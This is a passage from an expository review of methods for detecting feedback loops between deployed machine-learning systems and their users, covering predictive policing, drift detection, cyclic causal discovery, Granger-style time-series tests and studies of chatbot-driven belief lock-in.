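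Both results affect the loop because PredPol learned from gunshot calls as well as from robberies, assaults and car crime, and more recorded crime in an area raises its later risk score. The loop was therefore balancing for the serious crimes, since patrols reduced the records that had prompted them, and reinforcing for gunshot calls. The fall in serious crime was several times larger than the rise in gunshot calls, so if the software gave them similar weight, the loop as a whole was probably balancing, unlike the runaway urn. However, Jabri did not track later scores and had no data on where officers went.

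There was also weaker evidence that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents, which police rarely detect unless they are present. PredPol did not use traffic incidents in this jurisdiction, but a system that did could develop the reinforcing loop that Ensign and colleagues described.

Even these studies rely partly on police records, which can change when crime does not. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police records with a survey of victims in 21 areas of England and Wales. The two sources gave similar estimates of how police numbers affect property crime but different estimates for violent crime. A victim survey measures crimes whether or not the police looked for them, just as scanning a random sample of patients would find blood clots that the hospital's doctors had not looked for.

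### Changes that come from outside

Suppose that newsy results receive 10% of a search engine's clicks in May and 14% in June. The rise would be performative drift if the classifier's promotions caused it, or intrinsic drift if an election did. Engineers often monitor such changes with a drift detector, a program that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if the distribution has changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary detectors cannot distinguish the two kinds of drift. The detector receives the same clicks in both cases, so it raises the same alarm.

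A detector can also miss a loop. If promotions add four points to the share of clicks while a quiet month for news subtracts four, the share stays at 10% and the detector raises no alarm. A new model's release date can help identify the cause, but it is weak evidence if the company tends to release models just before busy periods. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test that imposes predictions in a fixed pattern, so it is an intervention.

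A feedback loop can raise a model's measured accuracy, so engineers who watch for a drop in accuracy as a sign of harmful drift can miss it. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a model that estimates house prices, where some buyers and sellers settle on a price close to the estimate. Those prices replace older ones in the training data, and the model retrains every 20 sales. When most users followed the estimates closely, the model's score on held-out data rose towards a perfect 1.0, because more and more of the prices were based on its own estimates.

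Khritankov suggests treating an unexplained improvement in a simple baseline model as a warning sign of a feedback loop. This is easy to check, but better record-keeping or a more uniform housing market could also improve the score. A loop can also exist without this sign, since accuracy sometimes fell in simulations where fewer than half of the users followed the estimates.

### What a log must contain

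No log makes every loop identifiable, but some omissions rule out an analysis before it begins. For each decision, a system should record:

- the output it showed, and where
- the alternatives it could have shown
- the probability of each, or at least their relative probabilities
- the version of the model
- the time of the output, of the response, and of any training that used the response.

Jabri's study depended on predictions that no officer ever received, which shows the value of recording alternatives. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show that recording a single alternative can be enough if the system chooses partly at random. Suppose a search engine was four times as likely to show a user a news page as a recipe, so that between those two, the news page had an 80% chance and the recipe 20%. The analyst can treat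 the choice as a small experiment and weight each click by 1/0.8 if the news page appeared or 1/0.2 if the recipe did. Averaged over many such choices, this estimates how news pages affect clicks even when the log omits the user's tastes, which would otherwise confound the comparison.

The result applies to news pages as the engine selects them, along with anything else that sets them apart, such as shorter headlines. It covers only the link from output to response. It also requires real randomness, so it doesn't work for an engine that promotes strictly by a cutoff score.

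Companies do not routinely record these probabilities. Athey and colleagues explain that calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and that many systems draw an item at random without working out its exact probability. Recording one alternative and a ratio takes less computation. For a chatbot, a company can generate a second answer to the same prompt and save the probability of both, which roughly doubles the computation for that query. If it hasn't saved the probabilities, it can sample more answers later, provided it kept the prompt and the same version of the model is still available. Providers of language models often keep old versions running, but operators of recommenders usually don't.

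An analyst also needs the version and the times to trace the return half of the loop, from users' behavior back to the model. If users clicked on an item on Tuesday, and engineers trained Friday's model on data that ended on Monday, those clicks cannot have influenced Friday's model through training. Without both dates, an analyst could easily count the clicks as feedback.

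## Can a loop be recovered from a single snapshot of data?

Analysts can sometimes recover a loop from a single snapshot, but only with strong assumptions. A snapshot is a table with one row per item and no record of what happened when, such as each item's exposure and clicks over one day. Analysts use cyclic causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph that may contain loops. A regression of exposure on clicks mixes the effects in both directions, so these algorithms rely on which variables are independent, what shape the noise has, and how the data differ between places or periods.

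### What independence can reveal

If a table contains only exposure and clicks, an independence test can show only whether they are related. Tests can reveal more when the table has more variables. Suppose it also records whether an editor featured each item, which directly affects only its exposure, and how attractive its headline is, which directly affects only its clicks. Editors ignore headlines when they choose items, so featuring and headline attractiveness are independent.

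Richardson (1996), in *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs*, describes an algorithm for such cases. It assumes that the table includes every common cause and that effects do not cancel out. In outline, it works like this:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Disconnect two variables if they are independent, either in the whole table or among items that have the same values of some other variables.
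3. Find two disconnected variables that are both still connected to a third. If they were independent without fixing the third, then the third does not cause either of them.
4. Check whether the two disconnected variables are also independent among items with the same value of the third, fixing further variables if necessary.

In the example, step 2 removes only the connection between featuring and headlines. Featuring stays connected even to clicks, because clicks also affect exposure. Among items with the same exposure, those that no editor featured must have gained their exposure some other way, often by attracting clicks. Step 3 shows that exposure and clicks do not cause featuring or headlines. Step 4 shows that featuring and headlines are independent among items with the same exposure and clicks.

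This last result gives the loop away. Let F stand for featuring and H for the headline, and add them to the equations for exposure (X) and clicks (Y):

X = aY + F + u

Y = bX + H + v

Among items with the same exposure X and clicks Y, F + u is constant because it equals X − aY, and H + v is constant because it equals Y − bX. Knowing that an editor featured an item therefore helps to predict u but not H. Without a loop, the connections that survived step 2 would mean that featuring and headlines both fed into the same equation. Fixing exposure and clicks would then fix a sum containing both F and H, so items that editors had not featured would tend to have better headlines, and F and H would be dependent.

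The algorithm detects that exposure and clicks cause each other, but two graphs still fit the data. In the first, featuring directly affects exposure and headlines directly affect clicks. In the second, featuring directly affects clicks and headlines directly affect exposure. Independence tests cannot distinguish between these graphs, but anyone who knows what editors do can rule out the second.

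### Why curved effects weaken the evidence

Richardson's algorithm uses d-separation, a rule for reading independences from a graph. Conditioning on a variable blocks every path through it, unless two arrows on the path both point into the variable, in which case conditioning opens the path. The rule holds for loops with linear effects but can fail when the effects are nonlinear.

Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, give an example with four variables in a ring. Each variable is an S-shaped function of the one before it, plus noise. According to d-separation, fixing variables 2 and 4 should make variables 1 and 3 independent, but they remain dependent. The reason can be seen in Ni's formula for the joint probability of the variables, which multiplies the probabilities of the noise terms by a correction factor.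 For this ring, the factor is 1 minus the product of the four slopes. It is constant in a linear loop, but in a curved loop the slopes change with the values of the variables, so the factor makes variables 1 and 3 dependent even when 2 and 4 are fixed.

Forré and Mooij use a more cautious rule called sigma-separation. It groups variables that all affect one another, directly or indirectly. Fixing a variable on a chain of arrows blocks the chain only if the next arrow leads out of that variable's group. Two variables in the same loop therefore never become independent, whatever else the analyst fixes.

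In the editor example, sigma-separation, unlike d-separation, does not predict that featuring and headlines are independent among items with the same exposure and clicks. The remaining pattern also fits a system without a loop, in which featuring and headlines each affect both exposure and clicks, and exposure affects clicks. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) shows that every graph with loops has a loop-free counterpart with the same sigma-separations. Independence patterns therefore cannot prove that a loop exists unless the analyst knows that the effects are linear or has some other reason to trust d-separation.

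A single snapshot can still rule out a loop. Suppose featuring an item raises its exposure, but among items with the same exposure, being featured has no association with clicks. If clicks affected exposure, that association would exist, unless the effects happened to cancel. So clicks don't affect exposure, and there is no loop between them. This conclusion requires a large dataset, because a weak association might not show up in a small one.

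Mooij and Claassen also proved that an existing algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, gives correct results for systems with loops, although its designers assumed there were none. It allows for hidden common causes and can handle hundreds or thousands of variables if there are few links between them. Forré and Mooij's algorithm, which searches through possible graphs, can handle only five to seven. Fast Causal Inference reports the features shared by all the graphs that fit the independences and marks the rest as undecided.

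### What the shape of the noise adds

Independence tests use only part of the information in the data. Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues (2008), in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis*, also use the shape of the noise distribution. Their model is x = Bx + e, where x is the list of variables, B is a table of the direct effects between them, and e is the list of noise terms. They assume linear effects and independent noise terms, at most one of which is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

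Suppose the two-variable loop again has b = 0.4 for the effect of exposure on clicks and a = 0.5 for the return link, and that noise is rare but large. Nothing unusual happens to most items, but editors feature a few (a jump in u), and the headlines of a few others catch on (a jump in v). As before, each unit of u adds a total of 1.25 units of exposure and 0.5 clicks, so the featured items lie on a line with a slope of 0.4 in a plot of clicks against exposure. Each unit of v adds a total of 0.625 units of exposure and 1.25 clicks, so the items with popular headlines lie on a line with a slope of 2.

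The analyst can read both slopes from the plot but does not know which line comes from which noise. There are two ways to assign them:

| | Correct assignment | Swapped assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the line with slope 0.4 | Noise in exposure | Noise in clicks |
| Source of the line with slope 2 | Noise in clicks | Noise in exposure |
| Effect of exposure on clicks (b) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Effect of clicks on exposure (a) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
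| Loop gain (ab) | 0.2 | 5 |

Real noise is rarely this regular, but independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, can find the same directions in a less orderly cloud of points. It recovers the mixing matrix, which lists how much each noise term contributes in total to each variable. It doesn't recover the order of the noise terms, so the analyst still has to decide which equation belongs to which variable. Without a loop, only one order is possible, because every other order would require dividing by zero.

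The method fails when the noise is Gaussian. As in the earlier example of four systems that produce the same log, the only usable information in the data is two variances and one covariance. These three numbers cannot determine the model's four unknowns: a, b and the two noise variances.

To choose between the two assignments, Lacerda and colleagues assume the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out. With a gain of 5, disturbances would keep growing, so the swapped system could not have settled at the values in the table. They proved that reversing a loop replaces its gain with the reciprocal, so a loop and its reversal cannot both be stable. If no two loops share a variable, at most one solution is stable. They tested the method on 15,000 simulated rows from a system of five variables, three of which formed a loop with a gain of 0.6. The method produced two candidates, and the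 stable one was correct.

The stability assumption is risky if the aim is to find runaway feedback, because it rules out a runaway loop in advance. If the true gain were 5 and the platform took its snapshot before the growth hit a limit, the method would still return 0.2.

The assumption also works less well for systems that adjust continuously instead of in steps. Under Ni's condition for continuous adjustment, a balancing loop between two variables is stable however large its gain. The earlier platform that shows popular items less often has a = −0.4 and b = 0.4. In the swapped solution, a is 2.5 and b is −2.5, so clicks raise exposure and exposure lowers clicks. If the platform adjusts exposure continuously, both solutions are stable, so only common sense rules out the swapped one.

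### Overlapping loops and instruments

Requiring stability may not narrow the solutions to one when loops share a variable. Suppose exposure affects both clicks and shares, and both affect exposure in return. The loop through clicks has a gain of −1.5 and the loop through shares has a gain of 0.75. They partly offset each other, so the system settles. Another stable solution fits the data equally well, but in that one shares affect clicks instead of exposure, and the two loops have gains of −0.67 and 0.5. An engineer who wanted to weaken the feedback would draw different conclusions from the two solutions.

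An instrument, an outside source of variation that affects one variable directly and the others only through it, can help to choose between them. If editors use a fixed rota to choose which items to feature, featuring could be an instrument for exposure. Ni reports that Jin and colleagues proved in 2025 that instruments identify every link if each loop contains a variable with its own instrument, the noise is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Exposure belongs to both loops in the example, so one instrument for exposure would be enough.

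Instruments also work with Gaussian noise. Suppose that when an editor features an item, its exposure ends up 1.25 units higher and its clicks 0.5 higher. The effect of exposure on clicks is then 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, whatever the noise distribution. An instrument for clicks would give the effect of clicks on exposure in the same way. Ni reports a more general result by Sarkar and colleagues, also from 2025, for systems in which every variable has an instrument. Their method allows both loops and hidden confounders.

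Finding a variable that qualifies is the hard part. If editors feature items they expect to be popular, featuring is also related to clicks in other ways, and the calculation gives the wrong answer.

### Finding groups instead of links

An analyst may only need to know whether a loop exists. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, show that this is easier than finding every link. The possible solutions from independent component analysis all have the same groups of variables that all affect one another, and the same links between groups. The solutions differ only within these groups.

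In the five-variable system that Lacerda and colleagues simulated, variable 1 affects a loop of variables 2, 3 and 4, and the loop affects variable 5. If the analyst reverses the loop, the arrow from variable 1 points to variable 4 instead of variable 2, but variable 1 still affects the loop and the loop still affects variable 5. Graph theorists call the simplified graph, which treats the loop as a single node, the condensation.

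Any group of two or more variables contains a loop, and the analyst can find it without assuming stability. In the exposure example, both solutions put exposure and clicks in one group. But the condensation does not show whether the gain is 0.2 or 5, and it cannot be used to predict what would happen to clicks if engineers set exposure. Madaleno and colleagues can predict the effects of hard interventions only when the interventions set every variable in a group.

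Their algorithm runs independent component analysis, picks one valid order of the equations, treats small coefficients as zero, and then finds the groups. It is fast because it doesn't need to list every valid order. In simulations with 100 variables and 100,000 rows, it took about ten seconds, while a method that tries to recover individual links took nearly three hours. The algorithm identified the links between groups well from 10,000 rows, but needed up to 100,000 to identify the groups reliably.

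Whether a loop is detected can depend on the cutoff for small coefficients. Most of the simulations used a cutoff of 0.1 and had no true link weaker than 0.5. With the same cutoff, a platform whose return link was 0.05 would appear to have no loop. If the cutoff is too low, chance patterns in the data can join separate groups and create a false loop.

Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, work out how much data any method would need to recover the condensation. In the worst case, the number of rows must be at least proportional to:

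s log(ep/s) + d log(ep/d)

Here p is the number of variables, s is the size of the largest group, d is the largest number of outside variables that directly affect any one group, and e is about 2.718. With 50 variables, pairs as the largest groups, and one outside cause per group, the formula gives about 13. This figure is useful for comparisons, not as a number of rows. Raising the number of variables from 50 to 5,000 only doubles it, to 27, while keeping 50 variables and raising the size of the largest group from 2 to 10 more than doubles it, to 31. Large feedback groups therefore take many rows to identify, even in a table with few columns.

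Weak links also increase the amount of data needed. As both links in a two-variable loop shrink towards zero, the data become indistinguishable from data without a loop, even though the loop still exists. Oh and colleagues' guarantee for their algorithm, BlockExo, depends on how clearly the statistical tests separate wrong answers from right ones. If that margin halves, the guarantee may require four times as many rows.

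BlockExo looks for the smallest group of variables that nothing outside the group affects. To test whether exposure forms such a group alone, it predicts clicks from exposure and checks whether the prediction errors are independent of exposure. If clicks affect exposure, the errors and exposure share noise, so the test fails. Clicks alone fail for the same reason, but exposure and clicks together pass, so the algorithm identifies them as a loop. It then adjusts for this group and searches the remaining variables.

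In simulations with 50 variables and one outside cause per group, BlockExo recovered the whole condensation in all 20 runs from 384 rows when the loops were separate, and from 512 rows when they overlapped. In the same two settings, the method of Madaleno and colleagues, with a cutoff of 0.2, succeeded in 12 and 13 of the 20 runs. With two outside causes and overlapping loops, the two methods did equally well at 768 rows. BlockExo had the advantage of being given correct upper limits on group size and the number of outside causes. An analyst who set these limits too low for a real platform could miss a large group.

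### Hidden causes and changing conditions

The condensation methods assume that the table records every common cause. Suppose it omits breaking news, which raises both exposure and clicks. News adds a third line to the plot of rare, large noise, and this line has a slope of 1 if news ends up raising exposure and clicks equally. The analyst must then decide which line comes from noise in exposure, which from noise in clicks, and which from the hidden cause. Even if the analyst assumes the loop is stable, three solutions remain, with gains of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5.

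For linear non-Gaussian systems with any arrangement of loops and hidden causes, Dai and colleagues (2026), whose work Ni reviews, describe which graphs can produce the same data. They also give a procedure for moving from one such graph to another. The result is again a class of graphs. Their proof that the procedure finds the right class also assumes that the analyst has already separated the noise sources perfectly, including the hidden ones, which is hard to do with real data.

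Comparing several snapshots can remove the effect of a hidden cause. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that compares data from different environments, such as regions or months. Suppose editors feature items more unevenly in June than in May, which raises the variance of u by 1, and nothing else changes. The variance of exposure then rises by 1.5625, and the covariance of exposure and clicks rises by 0.625. Dividing the rise in covariance by the rise in variance gives 0.4, the effect of exposure on clicks. If breaking news is equally common in both months, it adds the same amount to each month's covariance and cancels out of the difference.

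The analyst does not have to know which variable became more or less noisy. For two variables, each comparison between environments gives one equation, where Δ means the change from one environment to the other:

(1 + ab) × ΔCov(X, Y) = b × ΔVar(X) + a × ΔVar(Y)

Two unknowns require two comparisons, and therefore three environments that differ from one another in different ways. The swapped solution, with coefficients of 2.5 and 2, satisfies the same equation, so the analyst still needs stability or outside knowledge to rule it out. The method can also estimate where the outside changes occurred and how strong they were. It works with Gaussian noise because it uses only variances and covariances.

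backShift needs the links and the confounding to stay the same in every environment. The outside changes must also be independent of the existing noise and uncorrelated across variables. An election month would break these conditions by making news a stronger common cause. Retraining could break them too, because a new model may respond to clicks differently. For a recommender, weeks when the same version of the model was running are more suitable than weeks before and after a release.

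Another problem arises when the recorded variables are mixtures of those that form the loop. For example, a platform might log two engagement scores that each combine interest, habit and satisfaction in unknown proportions. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Causal Games* that if the mixing is unknown, data from ordinary use of a stable linear system leave the links among two or more underlying variables completely undetermined. Non-Gaussian noise does not solve this, but knowing some of the links in advance or calibrating the measurements can help.

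### How well deployed AI systems fit

The methods based on independent component analysis need noise in every equation, but many deployed models are deterministic. If a recommender computes exposure from clicks alone by a fixed formula, the noise term u is zero. Every item then lies on the line X = 0.5Y, and the data are consistent with any effect of exposure on clicks. Reading the code would confirm that the effect of clicks on exposure is 0.5 but would not help identify the effect of exposure on clicks. A platform that sometimes shows items at random, regardless of their scores, adds the missing noise. If it records those random choices, they can also serve as an instrument.

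Timing is a bigger obstacle for loops that run through retraining. Lacerda and colleagues say their equations fit a system that has settled when the analyst records it, or data averaged over a period in which the variables react to one another many times while the noise stays constant. A score that uses live click-through rates might meet this condition within a day. A recommender that engineers retrain weekly would not, because each trip around the loop takes a week. An item would need three weeks to get within 1% of its final values with a gain of 0.2, and 44 weeks with a gain of 0.9. Few news stories stay equally interesting for 44 weeks. Methods that use the order of events suit such loops better.

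Some systems never settle. For example, many rankings use running totals, such as an item's clicks since publication. Each day's total is the previous total plus the new clicks, so the variable affects itself with a coefficient of 1. Lacerda and colleagues exclude this case because they have no solution for it. An analyst could replace the total with clicks per day, but the ranking might still depend on the total.

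Other systems settle, but can do so at more than one point. In the urn model of predictive policing, two neighbourhoods with equal crime rates could end up with almost any split of patrols, depending on early luck. Mooij and Claassen require the equations to have a single solution for each set of noise values. The urn model violates this condition. A recommender that promotes only items above a cutoff might too, because an item that starts just above the cutoff could stay there while an identical item that starts just below it is never promoted.

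The rows also need to be independent, but on most platforms they are not, because items compete for limited places and users influence one another. If one video spreads widely, it takes exposure from others, and friends who watch it together may all click on the same thing next. A table with a million rows may then contain far less information than a million independent rows would. Treating a whole region or community as one row would reduce the problem but leave far fewer rows.

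Selection bias is another problem. Forré and Mooij, like Mooij and Claassen, assume that whether a record enters the dataset does not depend on the variables under study. But many logs contain only items that the recommender showed. Among those items, high predicted appeal and an editor's support might be negatively correlated because either was enough to get an item shown. An algorithm could wrongly infer a causal link from this correlation.

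Finally, the recorded variables may have the wrong form. Exposure and clicks are probably far from Gaussian, which helps, since a few popular items often account for much of the total. But an individual click is a yes-or-no event, and Ni points out that being non-Gaussian is not enough for the linear non-Gaussian argument to apply to discrete data. The argument depends on adding up independent noise terms. Ni lists the combination of discrete data, feedback and hidden confounders as a topic for future research. Averaging clicks over many users gives a more suitable variable but can hide loops that affect only some users.

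These methods have rarely been tested outside simulations. Lacerda, Forré, Madaleno, Oh and their co-authors all tested their algorithms on simulated data, not on logs from a deployed AI system. Ni introduces causal discovery in general with applications from cell biology, psychology and finance. Madaleno and colleagues explain that they know of no public dataset from a system with loops for which researchers agree on the true graph in enough detail. Even for protein signalling, where biologists believe feedback exists, the standard reference graphs contain no loops.

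An AI company could provide part of such a test, because its engineers can work out the return link from the model's code. They could run an algorithm on the logs without giving it the link and compare its estimate with the true value. If the algorithm got the link wrong, they would have good reason to distrust its estimate of how users respond.

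## What can be learned from records made over time?

Dated records separate effects that a snapshot mixes together, because a cause comes before its effect. Suppose exposure and clicks affect each other with a delay of one day, and a log has one row per item per day:

Xₜ = aYₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Yₜ = bXₜ₋₁ + vₜ

As before, X is exposure, Y is clicks, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The noise terms u and v still have a variance of 1, but they are now drawn anew each day t. Regressing today's exposure on yesterday's clicks gives 0.5, the true strength of the return link, because yesterday's clicks contain none of today's noise. Regressing today's clicks on yesterday's exposure gives 0.4.

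### Two competing forecasts

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, turned this idea into a test for causality and feedback. The analyst forecasts tomorrow's clicks twice, once from past clicks alone and once from past clicks and past exposure. If the second forecast is more accurate, exposure "Granger-causes" clicks. The analyst then forecasts exposure from past exposure, with and without past clicks. Feedback, in Granger's sense, means each variable helps forecast the other.

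In the example, adding past exposure cuts the error variance of the click forecast from 1.16 to 1.00, and adding past clicks cuts that of the exposure forecast from 1.25 to 1.00. With real data, improvements are harder to judge because an extra variable almost always improves the fit to the data used to build the forecast. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, argued for comparing the forecasts on later data instead.

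A vector autoregression extends the method to several series, using one equation per variable to predict it from the recent past of all of them. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike took this approach to identifying feedback systems in *On the use of a linear model* (1968), a year before Granger's paper. He then wrote in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction* that he expected autoregressive models to handle noisy feedback systems where the direct use of frequency-based methods had failed.

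With 20 series and five lags, each equation has 100 coefficients, too many for most logs. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) describes PCMCI, a method that looks for a smaller set of links in two steps:

1. For each variable, start with all the earlier values that might affect it, and drop those that are independent of it once the analyst accounts for others.
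2. Test each possible lagged link again, holding fixed the values that survived step 1 for both the supposed effect and the supposed cause.

Accounting for the past of both series removes many of the false links that appear because many series change slowly. For example, if exposure and clicks both happen to drift upwards for a month, 30 days of agreement can look like 30 separate pieces of evidence of a link.

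PCMCI assumes that a link present on one day is present on every day. Retraining can break this assumption, so an analyst may have to study each model version separately, with less data for each. PCMCI also assumes that the data include every common cause. A variant called LPCMCI, which *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) reviews, allows for hidden common causes.

### When the platform follows an exact rule

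Lagged methods need exposure to vary for reasons other than clicks. Control engineers call this the closed-loop identification problem. A thermostat, for example, runs the heater hardest on the coldest days. If it works well, the room temperature barely changes, so heating appears to have no effect in a log of heating and temperature.

The same thing can happen with a recommender. Suppose that clicks partly persist from day to day and also respond to exposure, and that the recommender sets exposure by a fixed formula:

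Yₜ = 0.3Yₜ₋₁ + 0.4Xₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Xₜ = 0.5Yₜ

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + vₜ. The log therefore shows only that today's clicks predict tomorrow's with a coefficient of 0.5. This is consistent with the true system, but also with one in which clicks persist with that coefficient and exposure has no effect, and more data cannot distinguish the two.

A change in the recommender's formula can reveal the effect of exposure on users. Suppose engineers raise the recommender's response from 0.5 to 0.8, users stay the same, and the coefficient estimated from the log rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The increase of 0.3 in the response has added 0.12 to the coefficient, so the effect of exposure is 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4. Random variation in exposure would also make it possible to estimate this effect.

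Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, found a third way out, which needs neither a new formula nor random recommendations. They want to measure the steerability of consumption, meaning how much users' consumption changes when the platform changes its action:

S(u, u′) = E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u′)] − E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u)]

In their notation, x is what a user consumes, u is what the platform recommends, and E is an average. They treat the platform as a controller that acts on a changing system:

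xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

The noise ξ stands for outside shocks to consumption, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin that leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos. The recommendation has no noise of its own, but the effect is identifiable because each recommendation depends on the previous one through r.

Suppose the platform sets this week's recommendation level by adding half of this week's clicks to half of last week's level, with clicks and levels both measured relative to average. Two users each click one unit more than average this week. The first had an average recommendation level last week, so the platform now gives 0.5 units. The second had a level of 1 last week because of an earlier burst of interest, so the platform now gives 1.0. If the second user clicks 0.2 more than the first next week, on average, dividing by the 0.5-unit difference in recommendations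 gives an effect of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 clicks per unit.

The comparison needs two shocks. The first gives users different recommendation histories, and the second brings users with different histories to the same level of clicks. Cheng and colleagues proved that, if the platform responds suitably to consumption, shocks in two successive periods are enough to identify steerability from one step of data. With fewer shocks, steerability is always unidentifiable under some starting conditions. In a linear system, one shock can be enough if the auditor observes more steps.

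In a linear system, an analyst can estimate how recommendations affect consumption by first predicting both this week's recommendations and next week's consumption from this week's consumption. The analyst then regresses the errors in the consumption prediction on the errors in the recommendation prediction. This gives the link from platform to user. The link from user to platform is the platform's own rule for choosing recommendations, which an auditor with access could check.

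The main difficulty is the assumption that shocks are independent from one period to the next. A Bitcoin boom often lasts for weeks, so a user whose interest rose last week would click more next week anyway, and the method would attribute the extra clicks to the recommendations. The model also assumes that only the recent past matters, unless the analyst records longer-term habits as part of x.

Cheng and colleagues tested that second assumption on US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action. After adjusting for demand in one earlier period, they estimated that demand was roughly 15% lower at high prices than at low ones. When they adjusted for nine periods, 73 of the 145 demand histories in the data never occurred with a high price, so they could not calculate the effect. Assuming a short memory makes the estimate possible, but avocado sales cannot show whether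 that assumption holds for users of a video platform.

### Hidden causes and slow records

A hidden common cause can make one variable predict another's later values without affecting them. Suppose breaking news raises exposure the same day, because editors react at once, and raises clicks a day later, when most people hear about it. If the news and the other noise have equal variances, each unit of exposure predicts 0.5 extra clicks the next day. Exposure then Granger-causes clicks, but changing exposure directly would not change clicks. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives the same warning about brain signals driven by a third process.

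Records that are coarser than the loop's delay can hide a real loop. In the first example of this section, exposure and clicks affect each other after one day. If the log contains only every second day, the equations become:

Xₜ = 0.2Xₜ₋₂ + noise

Yₜ = 0.2Yₜ₋₂ + noise

The two noise terms are independent. Each variable seems to depend only on its own past, and neither helps forecast the other. The 0.2 is the loop gain, but it looks like ordinary persistence. With daily or weekly totals, the links can instead appear as a correlation within the same period. Granger suggested that this apparently instantaneous causality often comes from slow recording or missing variables.

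### Too few retrainings

Suppose a company retrains its recommender every month, and an analyst wants to know whether the share of news that users read in one month affects the share that the next version recommends. After two years, there are 24 pairs of numbers. The standard error of a correlation close to zero is about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs:

1/√24 ≈ 0.2

A correlation usually has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so with 24 monthly retrainings, a correlation below roughly 0.4 is hard to detect. More users don't help much. With 100 million users instead of 100,000, the company knows each month's share more precisely, but it still has only 24 months of data. An election or a holiday affects many users at once, so averaging over more users doesn't remove its effect. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 400 monthly retrainings, or 33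 years.

Estimates are less precise when the series change slowly. If both series retain 70% of their deviation from average each month, 24 months contain about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 0.35. Testing several delays also makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who tests six delays in both directions runs 12 tests, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck is 46%.

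The problem is smaller for loops around single items, since each retraining includes thousands of items, although these items share many disturbances. It is also smaller for systems that retrain often. At the two-hour cycle that Cursor has reported, 400 retrainings would take about a month.

### Model releases as sudden changes

An analyst can study one large change, such as the release of a new model, instead of correlating many small ones. An interrupted time series extends the trend from before the release and compares it with what happened afterwards. A regression discontinuity in time tests for a jump between the periods just before and just after the release, and a regression kink tests for a sudden change in slope. These designs assume that everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly around that date.

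The assumption is riskier for dates than for scores. When a search engine promotes results that score above 0.7, more searches produce more results close to the cutoff, but a model release has only one day immediately before it and one immediately after. To get more data, the analyst has to include days further away, when other things may have changed. A company may also change its prices or interface on the release date. Even a perfect release study would measure only one link in the feedback loop, the effect of replacing one model with another.

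### Chat logs around new versions

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses model releases to look for a feedback loop between chatbots and their users' beliefs. It proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result, until people settle on a narrow set of ideas. In the paper's mathematical model, the chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each of n users gives the chatbot's opinion a weight of λ₂. If n × λ₁ × λ₂, the loop gain summed over all users, is greater than 1, the group never converges on the truth, however much evidence it gathers. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1, though people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

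The data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to GPT models. It contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract concepts from the conversations, arranged these in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their diversity score is 0 if all the concepts in users' messages are identical and 1 if they are unrelated.

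They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On their main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards all three times. Other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 update. Over the whole period, diversity on these topics fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

A shift in who used the site could also lower diversity, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity. All six versions of the analysis estimated lower diversity after updates, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity dropped.

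Later work gives further reason for caution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. The user population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study also found that WildChat over-represents expert users and contains many automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed many of these requests, but their argument still depends on WildChat's users resembling GPT users in general, because OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat conversations. The study did not measure the diversity of beliefs or test release dates, so its results weaken the argument without refuting it.

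In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These users' phrasing had become repetitive, but their first requests to GPT-4 differed clearly from their last ones to GPT-3.5. This looks like the opposite of the effect Qiu and colleagues found, but the studies differ in two ways. The users in this study chose to switch models, whereas Qiu and colleagues studied updates that the site made for everyone. This study also measured wording, not ideas, so people could vary their phrasing with a new model while raising a narrower range of ideas.

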